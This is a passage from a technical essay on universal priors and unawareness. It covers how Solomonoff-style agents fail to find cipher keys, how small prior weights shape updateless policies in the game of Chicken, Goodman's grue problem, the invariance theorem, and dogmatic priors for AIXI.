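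But Filan and colleagues also prove that Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time on data that come from a polynomial-time program, as the cipher's stream does. This sounds as if the agent could find the key after all. To get within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the right probability, the agent runs phases until the remaining ones can add too little to matter. If the program is $|p|$ bits long and prints $n$ bits in $f(n)$ steps, the number of phases this takes is about

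$$k=\log_2\frac{2^{2|p|}f(n)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of steps is roughly $2^k$ times $k$, so it contains the factor $2^{2|p|}$. This factor is a constant in the theorem because the program does not get longer as the data accumulate. For a 128-bit program, the constant is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. A speed prior penalizes a hypothesis for its running time, but the agent's difficulty is the time needed to find the hypothesis. Cryptographers design ciphers that run quickly but whose keys take a long time to find.

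Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI, the agent that plans with a universal prior, uses cutoffs instead. It considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps to choose an action. Each program also estimates its future reward, and the agent admits a program only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the program never overestimates this reward. At every turn, the agent runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Within the cutoffs, programs aren't penalized for being long or slow.

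If $l$ is 5,000, a program can contain AES and any key, but each turn can take $2^{5000}$ times $t$ steps. If $l$ is 3,050, a program can contain AES but not the sender's key, so it would have to search for the key, which would take more steps than any practical $t$.

### Predictors that people have built

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an agent that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man by playing them. Instead of the universal mixture, it used context-tree weighting, which averages over tree-shaped hypotheses. Each tree specifies how many of the latest bits to use in predicting the next one, and this number can depend on their values.

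Context-tree weighting averages exactly over all of the roughly $2\times10^{45}$ trees that use at most the previous 8 bits, which outnumber the 128-bit keys. It needs only nine small updates for each new bit, because the trees share branches and one calculation serves many trees. An agent cannot group AES keys this way, since changing one bit of a key makes the output unrecognizable. Context-tree weighting also covers only sources with limited memory, as Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Universal Predictors*. On the cipher's stream, its predictions would stay close to 1/2.

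Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate the universal prior by training neural networks on the output of random programs. They used a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each program for up to 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. In theory, a network that learned to predict this data perfectly would make the same predictions as a universal mixture with those limits.

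Larger networks did better. All of them beat a loose estimate of how well Solomonoff's method would do, calculated from the programs that generated the data. When the researchers trained networks on data from random context trees instead, the largest Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) matched the best possible predictor. Transformers trained on the random programs also did slightly better on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but Transformers did poorly on sequences longer than those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

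None of this training would help with the key. Each network saw at most 64 million sequences, so a program with a weight of $2^{-3128}$ would almost never appear among them. Also, 1,000 steps of this language are too few to encrypt even one block. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal way to learn which universal prior to use, but it is as incomputable as Solomonoff's method.

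*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) warns that a network's success at compression doesn't show that it approximates the universal prior, since the network may only have picked up statistical patterns. The difference shows in the cipher, where an ordinary compressor leaves a million bits of the stream at about a million bits, although a 3,128-bit program prints them all.

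Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much prediction error a slightly imperfect approximation of the ideal mixture can add. If a predictor's loss is $\eta$ bits higher than the mixture's on data drawn from that mixture, its extra squared error, averaged over environments in proportion to their weights, is at most about $0.69\,\eta$. In a single environment of weight $w$, however, the extra error can be of the order of $\eta/w$, and Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many environments some predictor does this badly.

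Their proof takes an opening stretch of data to which the ideal mixture gives a tiny probability $q$, and replaces the next $N$ predictions with 1/2. This adds at most one bit of loss per prediction, and only when that stretch occurs, so $\eta$ rises by at most $qN$. Likewise, the agent without the key has seen enough of the stream for an ideal agent to recognize it, but goes on predicting 1/2. With $q$ near $2^{-3128}$, it could do so for a billion bits, and for every possible key, without noticeably increasing $\eta$, so it would be almost perfect by the usual measure of success in training.

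Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare kinds of task a larger share of the training data. If AES streams with random keys made up half of the data, their theorem would guarantee that a network with a small $\eta$ predicts such streams well on average. But if AES is secure, no feasible network can achieve a small $\eta$ on that data.

### Short of computation, or unaware

One could say that the agent without the key is aware of the true hypothesis and only lacks the computation to find it. Someone facing a four-digit padlock is uncertain about the combination, but it would be odd to call her unaware of 4831. Similarly, the agent can test a particular key as soon as somebody suggests it.

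One could also describe the agent as unaware in every sense that affects its conduct, since its forecasts match those of an agent that has never heard of ciphers. Steele and Stefánsson propose that being aware of a possibility means being able to factor it into a decision without further reflection. The agent does not meet that definition, because it would first need about $10^{13}$ years of reflection.

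This second description is right about the forecasts but wrong about the agent's other choices. Suppose a stranger offers the agent a dollar if no program of under 5,000 bits prints the next million bits of the stream, and demands a million dollars if one does. An agent that is sure the stream comes from a coin should accept, since the chance of losing is less than $2^{-995{,}000}$, but an agent that suspects a cipher should refuse. It might also offer to buy the key, or look for a copy the sender has left unsecured. It can do this because it knows what form the hypothesis takes, even though it cannot tell which key is right. The padlock therefore seems the better comparison.

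An agent that receives the same stream but has never thought of ciphers takes the stranger's bet, and it would pay nothing for a slip of paper with the key on it. Yet it too can write a list that includes the true hypothesis, because it can list all programs. Any agent with a universal machine can do this, and the list includes everything computable, so being able to write such a list can't be enough for awareness. An agent that suspects a cipher has a much shorter list, and it can also describe what the programs on that list have in common and work out what to do if one of them is true.

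The two agents would benefit from different advice. The agent that suspects a cipher forecasts perfectly as soon as it is told the key. The other agent still forecasts 1/2 after being told "this might be a cipher", but it stops taking the bet. An ideal agent would need neither, because it would already have worked out both from the data.

It can be hard to tell whether a problem needs more computation or a new idea. One stage of the earlier attacks on 7-round AES required the attacker to try 256 values. According to Anthropic, the AI model found a calculation that gives the same result for all 256, which removed the need to guess and, with other improvements, made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. A cryptographer who had wanted a computer 200 times as fast could have used this idea instead. If somebody finds a fast attack on full AES, our agent, which thought it only needed more time, will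 have been unaware of a method.

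## A driver who never swerves: when a prior weight is too small to affect a policy

The right program in the cipher example had a weight of about $2^{-3128}$, but an ideal agent needed less than 400 bytes of data to overcome that. Low weights usually do little lasting harm, because evidence for a true hypothesis accumulates. But an agent sometimes has to choose a policy before any evidence arrives, and an updateless agent keeps to that policy whatever it learns. Macé and colleagues examine this situation using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The first driver to throw away her steering wheel wins, so both have a reason to commit early, before they have thought of everything that matters.

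### The game

In this version, the other driver moves first, and he can predict perfectly how Alice will respond. He either dares (drives straight) or swerves. Alice sees what he does and then chooses between the same two options. If he swerves and she dares, she gets 0, her best outcome. If he dares and she swerves, she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. She should always dare when he swerves, so she only has to decide what to do when he dares.

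Against a normal predictor, the driver's best policy is to dare if he dares, even though she would then get −10, and swerving would get her −1. The predictor works out her response in advance, so he dares if she would swerve, which gives her −1, and swerves to avoid the crash if she would dare, which gives her 0. Because he swerves, she never has to carry out her policy of daring in response.

The other driver may instead be a type that dares whatever Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call this type crazy, but note that such a driver may be rational with unusual preferences. In footnotes, they also count as crazy drivers who dare by mistake or because they wrongly predict that Alice will swerve.

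Let $p$ be the probability that the driver is crazy. Alice's expected payoffs are

$$U(\text{always dare})=(1-p)\times 0+p\times(-10)=-10p,\qquad U(\text{swerve if dared})=-1.$$

Always daring is therefore the better policy unless $p$ is greater than 1/10.

### A difference of one bit

Macé and colleagues leave open how Alice should choose $p$. They think that simplicity priors might be a useful starting point, though they are often intractable. One reader of their post doubted that such priors are useful even as a starting point. Macé and colleagues do not work out what a simplicity prior would imply for Alice, but the calculation is short.

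Suppose the two types are the only possibilities, and the crazy type takes $k$ more bits to describe than the normal one. It then has $2^{-k}$ times as much weight, so

$$p=\frac{2^{-k}}{1+2^{-k}}=\frac{1}{1+2^{k}}.$$

| Extra bits $k$ | Probability of the crazy type | Expected payoff from always daring | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | −5 | Swerve if dared |
| 3 | 1/9 | −1.11 | Swerve if dared |
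| 4 | 1/17 | −0.59 | Always dare |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −0.01 | Always dare |

At $k=3$, Alice plans to swerve when dared. At $k=4$, she plans to dare, as she would if she had never conceived of the crazy type. Any larger $k$ gives the same policy, so she drives the same way whether the weight is 1/17 or $2^{-5000}$.

A hypothesis in a universal prior has to account for all of Alice's data. If she has met many drivers who respond to predictions, a world in which this driver is an exception probably takes extra bits to describe, even though "always dare" is a much shorter program than a perfect predictor. If she has not met many such drivers, $k$ could be zero or negative, and she would plan to swerve. The value of $k$ also depends on the language in which she writes the descriptions.

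Small weights can also add up. Suppose there are eight different reasons why a driver might dare regardless, and each takes 6 more bits to describe than the normal type. Any one alone would have a probability of 1/65, too low to change Alice's policy. Together they have 8/64, or 1/8, of the normal type's weight, for a total probability of 1/9, so Alice should plan to swerve. A driver who had thought of only one or two of the eight would choose the wrong policy. An ideal agent with a universal prior would include all eight automatically, which is an advantage over an agent with a short list.

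### Larger stakes

The worse a crash is, the less probable a type can be and still affect Alice's policy. If a crash is $L$ times as bad as swerving, she should swerve when $p$ is greater than $1/L$, which means when $2^k$ is less than $L-1$. She should therefore swerve for a type that needs up to 3 extra bits when $L$ is 10, up to 9 when $L$ is 1,000, and up to 19 when $L$ is a million. Each doubling of $L$ adds about one bit. A type that needs 100 extra bits would affect her policy only if a crash were more than $10^{30}$ times as bad as swerving.

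The opposite problem arises if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Ten extra bits cut a program's weight by a factor of about a thousand, but they can raise the number it computes by far more. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) uses this to construct a series of hypotheses whose payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The expected value of a computable utility function therefore converges if and only if the function is bounded. De Blanc (2009) concludes in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that an agent with a Solomonoff-like prior and an unbounded, computable utility function of its perceptions cannot choose between policies by expected utility. The paper suggests that the simplest remedy may be to use a bounded utility function.

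But a bound on utility guarantees that some hypotheses will be too improbable to matter. Suppose that, by the full prior, the best policy beats every other by at least $g$, and that no two outcomes differ in utility by more than $R$. Deleting hypotheses with a total weight of less than $g/R$ then cannot change which policy is best. All the weights together sum to at most 1, so we can delete all but finitely many hypotheses and still stay below that limit. In any such decision, the ideal agent therefore chooses the same policy as some agent that has conceived of only a finite list of possibilities. (The list may be very long, and nobody can calculate which hypotheses have to be on it.)

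### Four drivers

Consider four versions of Alice, each of whom has just seen the other driver dare.

The updating driver chooses each act using her current beliefs. Her opponent has already dared, so she swerves, which gets her −1 instead of the −10 she would get by daring. She does not need to know which type he is, and she can't infer it from his move, because a normal predictor also dares against someone who will swerve.

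The updateless driver thought of the crazy type in advance and gave it a probability of $1/(1+2^k)$. If $k$ is 4 or more, her policy is to dare. When she sees the other driver dare, she can be certain that he is crazy, because a normal predictor would have swerved against her. She still follows her policy and dares, so they crash.

The closed-minded driver had never conceived of the crazy type and expected the other driver to swerve with probability 1. Macé and colleagues assume that the surprise makes her think of the new possibility. They call an agent closed-mindedly updateless if it ignores such growth in awareness and keeps to its plan, so this driver dares and crashes too. Closed-mindedness does not always determine what an agent should do, since the agent may discover a rule that makes the planned action impossible.

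The open-minded driver also starts out unaware of the crazy type. When her awareness grows, she asks what prior she should have started with over all the possibilities she now has in mind. She then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those that fit what she has already done. If she thinks she should have given the two types equal probability, she swerves. But if she applies the same simplicity rule as the updateless driver, she gives the crazy type the same probability of $1/(1+2^k)$, and she also crashes when $k$ is 4 or more.

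| Driver | $k=3$ | $k=4$ or more |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Swerves | Swerves |
| Updateless, aware of the type | Swerves | Crashes |
| Closed-minded, unaware at first | Crashes | Crashes |
| Open-minded, unaware at first | Swerves | Crashes |

The updateless driver's crash is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose $k$ is 4 and she plays 17 games, one of them against a crazy driver, as her prior leads her to expect. She loses 10 in total, while the updating driver loses 17 because every normal predictor dares against him and he also loses 1 to the crazy driver. This comparison depends on the prior being roughly right. If half of all drivers were crazy, the updateless driver would lose an average of 5 per game, while the updating driver would still lose 1.

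Open-mindedness therefore remedies unawareness, but it does not help when the rule for setting priors gives the new possibility too little weight. One of the people who proposed open-minded updatelessness explains, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that the original idea also let an agent revise its prior after reflecting on its principles for setting priors. The open-minded driver might decide that description length is a poor guide to other drivers and therefore raise $p$ above 1/10. The updateless driver could benefit from the same reflection, even though she was always aware of the crazy type.

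Being open-minded can also leave the driver worse off. At $k=3$, a normal predictor can foresee that if he dares, the open-minded driver will think of the crazy type and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues call this exploitation. They consider an alternative agent that returns to its old policy whenever changing it would let others exploit it. In Chicken, that agent always dares, even when swerving is better under its own revised prior. They prefer the original version.

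One commenter on their post objected that drivers would then compete to influence one another's priors, for example by acting crazy so that others take crazy drivers seriously. The reply was that a driver who had known about crazy types from the start would have wanted to swerve too. A simplicity prior limits the danger somewhat, since acting crazy may make Alice think of the crazy type but does not shorten its description.

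### What evidence can repair

Suppose now that the other driver cannot predict anything. He always swerves if he is sober and always dares if he is drunk. Let $p$ be the probability that he is drunk. Alice's expected payoff is $-10p$ if she always dares and $-p$ if she swerves when dared. Swerving is better for any positive $p$, whether it is 1/2 or $2^{-100}$.

In this game, Alice's choice of what to do when dared matters only if somebody dares her. Sober drivers never do, so the weight she gives them, however large, is irrelevant to the choice. In general, when a choice affects only one branch of events, only the relative weights of the hypotheses within that branch matter, and an updateless agent chooses as an updating agent would. The containment claim's emphasis on positive weight is justified here, because even a tiny weight on drunk drivers is enough for Alice to plan correctly, while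 a driver who has never conceived of them has no reason to prefer either plan.

What Alice would do when dared also affects whether a predictor dares her. *Geometric UDT* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory) gives two examples with the same contrast. In both, a machine has to serve human values, which are equally likely to favor puppies or rainbows, and it will soon be able to find out which. Making what people value is worth 90 if they value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. In the first example, only what the machine makes in the actual case counts, so following the evidence has an expected value of 95 and always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. In the second, what the machine would have made in the other case counts equally. Following the evidence is still worth 95, but always making rainbows is worth 100, so an updateless machine ignores what it learns.

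Evidence can raise a low weight in Chicken too, for example if Alice first watches the driver play against other people. A normal driver dares in half of these games, and a crazy one always dares. Each time he dares, the odds that he is crazy double, so it takes $k$ dares to make them even. If $k$ is 20, the probability that he is crazy starts at about one in a million, and 17 dares raise it to 1/9. Provided that he is not daring in order to influence her, an updateless Alice would plan to swerve after seeing 17 dares, just as an updating one would, because that plan affects only the cases in which she has seen them.

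Nothing similar happens when he dares Alice herself. With $k=20$ and a policy of always daring, she gave this event a probability of about one in a million, so it adds about 20 bits to her prediction loss, which is within the regret bound. From then on, she correctly predicts that he will never swerve. But her policy is good because normal predictors swerve when they foresee it. Those cases keep nearly all of the prior weight in her choice of policy, even though she knows she is not in one of them. More evidence that this driver is crazy cannot change her choice, because the choice uses the weights from before she saw any evidence.

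*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the essay with Omega's coin toss, describes a similar problem, in which possibilities keep influence they should have lost. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50 percent chance of ending up in a world of lizards who reward agents for having policies that respond to evidence in the ordinary way. The agent ends up on Earth and can see that there are no lizards, but if their reward is large enough, it still refuses to pay Omega. A broad prior such as Solomonoff's contains many such worlds. The essay concludes that an updateless agent with such a prior will probably not learn, and suggests that an agent should eventually update on each fact.

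A defender of updatelessness can reply that the agent departs from the best action in its own branch only when it has a good reason, namely a larger gain elsewhere. The essay's answer is that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior describes reality well. DiGiovanni objects more generally, in *Against dynamic consistency*, that an updateless policy is best only from the perspective of a prior the agent no longer holds, although it might have been reasonable earlier for the agent to convince itself to follow the policy. This seems right about Alice after the other driver has dared. But if she is known to reason this way, normal predictors will dare her every time, so she still has to weigh that loss against the risk of a crash when she decides what kind of driver to be.

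*Geometric UDT* proposes a compromise that treats the hypotheses like parties to a negotiation. The default is the policy an updating agent would follow, and no hypothesis may do worse than it would under that default. For Alice, the default gives −1 whether the driver is normal or crazy. Always daring gives 0 if he is normal but −10 if he is crazy, so the compromise rules it out, however improbable the crazy type is. Alice then avoids the crash but gives up every win against a normal driver, even if $k$ is 100. The difficulty would be greater with a universal prior, because almost any departure from the default turns out badly on some hypothesis it contains. The essay acknowledges that if every possible utility function has its exact negative among the hypotheses, no policy can improve on the default for all of them.

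### Whether a negligible weight is unawareness

When $k$ is 4 or more, the updateless driver and the closed-minded one drive the same way. There are still good reasons to deny that the updateless driver is unaware of the crazy type, although one could say that she is unaware of it for practical purposes.

The updateless driver can put a price on bets about whether the other driver is crazy, so she counts as aware of that possibility by Schipper's betting test. At $k=4$, she would pay up to about 6 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if he is crazy, and up to about 94 cents for one that pays a dollar if he is not. At $k=40$, the first ticket would be worth about a trillionth of a dollar, and an experimenter would need to offer an enormous prize to detect that she valued it at all. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2013) accepts that such experiments are often possible only in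 principle, and notes that reading the terms of an offer can itself make someone aware of an event.

Asking "Have you considered that he might dare whatever you do?" also affects the two drivers differently. The updateless driver's beliefs stay the same, while the closed-minded one has to think about a new possibility. Mentioning a possibility can matter a great deal to someone who was unaware of it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) analyzes a buyer who has not thought of some of her contractor's possible costs. If she has overlooked only high costs, a contractor who has them will tell her, because otherwise she would offer him no contract worth accepting. But no contractor will tell her about low costs if those are all she has overlooked. A buyer who gave low costs even a small probability would not depend on a contractor to mention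 them.

Someone who is unaware of a possibility cannot decide to give it a low weight. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) makes this point about an agent who suspects that her beliefs are incomplete. If she knew which models she was missing, she could "simply shift some small probability mass onto these models". Since she does not, she can only estimate how likely each action is to surprise her and how valuable it would be to learn something she could not have foreseen. Unlike this agent, the updateless driver has already given the possibility in question a low weight.

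She can also investigate. Suppose a reliable witness offers to tell her which type the other driver is before she settles on a policy. She would dare if he is normal and swerve if he is crazy, so her expected payoff would rise from $-10p$ to $-p$. The information is therefore worth

$$9p=\frac{9}{1+2^{k}}.$$

At $k=4$ this is about 0.53, so she would accept a loss more than half as large as the loss from swerving to hear what the witness knows. A driver who has never conceived of the crazy type would accept no loss, because she thinks she already knows the answer.

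The updateless driver is aware of the crazy type by Steele and Stefánsson's definition too, since she factored it into her decision and found that it did not change the result. But the practical difference between her and an unaware driver shrinks as $k$ grows. At $k=20$, the witness's information is worth less than 0.00001 to her. If the effort of asking outweighs that, she does not ask, and she drives as an unaware driver would.

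## Green and grue emeralds: concepts that have no short description

Alice's policy in Chicken depended on how many extra bits it takes to describe a crazy driver, and that number depends on the language of the description. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman used emeralds to show how much the choice of language matters. Call an object *grue* if someone observes it before January 1, 2030 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones we first see in the 2030s will be blue.

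A simplicity prior seems to favor "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue", because the definition of "grue" has to mention a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words we start with. Suppose a community has no words for green and blue, but has "grue" and "bleen", which means the same as "grue" with the two colors swapped. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, these people can express the green hypothesis only by saying that emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterward. This makes it the longer hypothesis in their language.

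People with eyes like ours can see that a stone is green without checking a calendar, but a universal prior works on bits, and the bits might come from an instrument that outputs 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. An agent that expects this instrument to keep outputting zeros expects emeralds observed after the date in grue's definition to be blue.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), which favors Solomonoff's theory, lists grue among the problems that the theory's supporters should show it can solve. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) treats "all emeralds are green" as a stand-in for scientific models in general. A solution therefore has to work for those models too, so a special rule against dates would not be enough.

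### What a universal machine fixes

Neth restates the riddle with two short programs. One prints zeros forever. The other counts to ten, printing a zero each time, and then prints ones forever. In an ordinary programming language the first program is shorter, so after ten zeros a simplicity prior favors another zero. But we could design a language with a basic instruction that prints ten zeros and then ones, and another that prints ten ones and then zeros. To print only zeros in that language, a program must use the first instruction for ten steps and then switch to the second. Neth calls such a universal machine "gruesome".

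The choice of a universal machine determines which concepts are basic and which need a definition. Rathmanner and Hutter show that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a code. Two machines that read programs in the same way give every string the same complexity, even if they are built differently. Sterkenburg remarks in *Universal Prediction* (2018) that choosing a prior answers Goodman's riddle by stipulation, because the prior determines which patterns to extend and how strongly.

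### The invariance theorem

A gruesome machine is still universal, so it can run any program written for an ordinary machine if it first reads a translator. This is the idea behind the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. Let $K_U(s)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $s$ on machine $U$. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $s$,

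$$K_U(s)\;\le\;K_V(s)+c.$$

To prove this, take the shortest string $z$ that makes $U$ behave like $V$ on whatever input follows, and let $c$ be its length. Let $p$ be the shortest program for $s$ on $V$. When $U$ reads $z$ followed by $p$, it prints $s$. So $U$ has a program for $s$ of length $c+K_V(s)$, and its shortest program for $s$ is no longer than that. The same argument with the machines swapped gives a bound in the other direction, perhaps with a different constant.

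The constant does not depend on $s$, so it matters less as the data grow. If each machine needs 1,000 bits to simulate the other, and a string's shortest program on one machine is a million bits long, the length of its shortest program on the other differs by at most 0.1 percent. *Law without law* (2017) notes that theorists treat results of this kind as a reason to pick any universal machine. But the weights that these two machines give to the same 50-bit hypothesis can differ by a factor of $2^{1000}$.

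The theorem applies to two fixed machines and every string. If we instead fix one string and vary the machine, Sterkenburg points out, the difference "can be literally anything". In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gives the example of a string $s$ that records the results of a million coin tosses. On a natural machine, random input produces $s$ with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine prints $s$ if its input starts with 0. If its input starts with 1, it runs the rest as the first machine would. This second machine is also universal, but it produces $s$ with a probability of more than 1/2.

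The predictions of two universal predictors may never converge on some sequences, even with unlimited data. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there is another, and a sequence, on which their predictions do not converge, correcting his earlier claim that they always do. Such sequences are exceptional, since universal predictors converge with probability 1 on data from a computable process.

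### A prior that prevents exploration

A bad choice of machine can do permanent harm to an agent that acts. AIXI is an agent that plans with a universal prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy almost unconditionally. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

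Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture over environments, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let $\pi$ be the policy. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The dogmatic prior is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

$\xi'$ is universal because $\xi$ gives every computable environment some weight and $\xi'$ only scales those weights down. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so the odds are 100 to 1 that disobedience leads to hell. If the agent disobeys, it can expect at most about 0.0099, even if its expected reward under $\xi$ is the maximum. It therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. While it obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the odds never change.

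The agent's predictions are excellent throughout. On the data it actually sees, $\xi'$ gives at least half the probability that $\xi$ gives, so it never loses more than one extra bit. But suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and $\pi$ is a policy of guessing only every third bit correctly. The agent then earns an average of 1/3, less than it would earn by tossing a coin, even if it has worked out what every bit will be. (An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes this trap, because no later punishment can deter it.)

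A machine doesn't have to be absurdly contrived to do this. The dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with only $\lceil\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$ extra bits, which is 7 in this example. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the number of extra bits is about the length of a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$. This needn't be long if the policy is to do nothing. A small constant in the invariance theorem therefore does not guarantee sensible behavior.

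Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes an agent with a finite lifetime indifferent between all its actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops the time-bounded version of AIXI from taking any action. One remedy for the dogmatic prior is to make the agent explore regardless of its beliefs. But as Leike and Hutter acknowledge, the agent must then do things it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and in a world with real traps, it may be right about the danger.

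### The search for a natural machine

These problems would matter less if we could identify the right machine. Solomonoff looked for an objective one. In a 2009 paper that Sterkenburg quotes, he recalled that he had long felt the dependence on a machine was "a serious flaw".

Müller's attempt builds on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The machine with the million coin tosses built in can imitate the natural one after reading a single bit, but the natural one needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller therefore considers a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the walk feeds the current machine a random bit and moves to the machine that it imitates on the rest of its input, skipping any bit that would lead to a machine that isn't universal. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that share would be small for unnatural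 machines and could serve as each machine's weight.

Müller proved that the walk never settles. He constructs a series of universal machines in which the first turns into the second with probability 1/2, the second into the third with probability 3/4, the third into the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The chance of continuing along this series forever is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\cdots\approx 0.289.$$

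The walk can thus wander off and never return, and the long-run share of every machine is zero.

Müller traces the failure to the more general fact that we can rename the outputs of all machines by any computable one-to-one rule without changing which machines imitate which. Flipping every bit after the tenth, for example, swaps a run of zeros with ten zeros followed by ones. A weighting of all machines that depends only on how they imitate one another therefore cannot favor green over grue. Müller found smaller sets of machines on which the walk settles, but renaming the outputs of any such set gives another that works equally well. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine will fail for the same reason.

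*Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) samples Turing machines rather than picking one. It runs them on a blank tape and rates a string as more complex the more rarely they print it. It calls the result an objective estimate. The method is useful to psychologists because they mostly work with short strings, for which the choice of machine is crucial. But the sample depends on how we list the machines, and a different set of basic instructions would put different machines first.

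Leike and Hutter consider a more modest requirement, that a machine and some agreed reference machine be able to imitate each other using short programs. They object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. The requirement also doesn't exclude dogmatic machines whose policies are short.

Goodman answered that we should extend "green" rather than "grue" because people have used "green" successfully in many past predictions. He called such words entrenched. This is reasonable advice for a community with a history of predictions, but a universal prior assigns its weights before any predictions have succeeded.

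### Most classifications have no short rule

No machine can make every concept short. A concept that sorts 1,000 stones into two groups corresponds to a string of 1,000 bits, with a 1 for each stone that falls under it. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$. The programs that are at least $c$ bits shorter than that number at most

$$1+2+4+\cdots+2^{\,n-c}=2^{\,n-c+1}-1,$$

and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^{c-1}$ has a description that saves $c$ bits or more. With $c=11$, fewer than one in 1,024 of the ways to sort the stones has a rule even 11 bits shorter than a complete list.

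Changing the machine changes which classifications have short rules, but on every machine they are a tiny minority. Short names are also scarce, because the weights can add up to no more than 1. If 1,024 concepts had 10-bit names, their weights would total 1, leaving none for any other concept.

An agent can still learn a classification that has no short rule. Suppose a dealer tossed a coin for each of 1,000 numbered emeralds to decide whether to replace it with glass. An agent that tests the stones in order loses about 1,000 bits, because nothing it has seen helps it predict the next result. If it then tests them all again, it loses almost nothing, because a short program can predict the second round by copying the results of the first. The agent couldn't have described "the glass ones" briefly in advance, but after the first round it can do so by referring to its own records.

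(Some concepts have no definition of any length as a program, such as what a halting oracle computes.)

### Learning a concept

Most useful concepts lie between these extremes. Suppose an agent keeps records of emeralds, including their density, their price and how they glow under ultraviolet light. Some of the stones come from a laboratory rather than a mine. On the agent's machine, a definition of "synthetic" takes 300 bits, and each use of the term after that takes 10. A hypothesis that uses it five times needs

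$$300+5\times 10=350$$

bits for it. If "synthetic" were a basic word of the machine, the hypothesis would need only 50. A hypothesis that uses it once would go from 310 bits to 10. Every hypothesis that uses the concept therefore starts with a penalty of $2^{-300}$, compared with the weight it would have if the concept were basic.

An agent that learns the concept may switch to a machine on which the concept is basic, changing its prior. Or it may only gain a shortcut that leaves the prior unchanged. Which of these happens depends on how the agent gets the concept.

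It might learn from the stones themselves. Let $\xi_C$ be the universal mixture for a machine on which "synthetic" is basic. The agent's own machine can run any program for that machine after reading the 300-bit definition, so by the argument for the invariance theorem,

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;2^{-300}\,\xi_C(x).$$

The original mixture contains $\xi_C$, the mixture that has the concept, with a weight of $2^{-300}$. If the records become $2^{320}$ times as probable under $\xi_C$ as under all the hypotheses without the concept, the odds in its favor reach $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. Bayes's rule has then had almost the same effect as changing to a machine on which the concept is basic, and the agent predicts almost as if it had used that machine all along. If this evidence came from density, a new hypothesis about the price of synthetic stones doesn't have to overcome the 300 bits again.

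A jeweler might instead tell the agent the definition. Her words are also data, and if nothing in the records made them predictable, all the leading hypotheses lose about 300 bits on them. A hypothesis can now refer to her words instead of containing the definition, so it no longer has the penalty relative to its rivals. This too is ordinary updating. Hutter's suggestion to measure a theory's length given background knowledge has the same effect.

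The agent might also think of the concept without any new data. If it then recalculates all its weights as though the concept were basic, every hypothesis that uses "synthetic" gains a factor of $2^{300}$, as if 300 bits of evidence had arrived. Bayes's rule cannot produce this change, because there is no new data to update on, and an ideal agent should not make it. If coining a word raised a hypothesis's probability, learning the word "grue" would have given Goodman's readers more reason to expect blue emeralds.

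But a new word can help an agent search without changing any weights. A machine that checks $10^{18}$ programs a second, shortest first, can get through all those of up to 50 bits in a few milliseconds, but those of up to 350 bits would take more than $10^{79}$ years. With "synthetic" as a basic word, the agent may quickly find a hypothesis it would otherwise never have reached. It can still count the original 300 bits against that hypothesis when comparing it with others. This is awareness growth by Steele and Stefánsson's definition, because the agent can now use the hypothesis in a decision, even though the agent's prior is the same.

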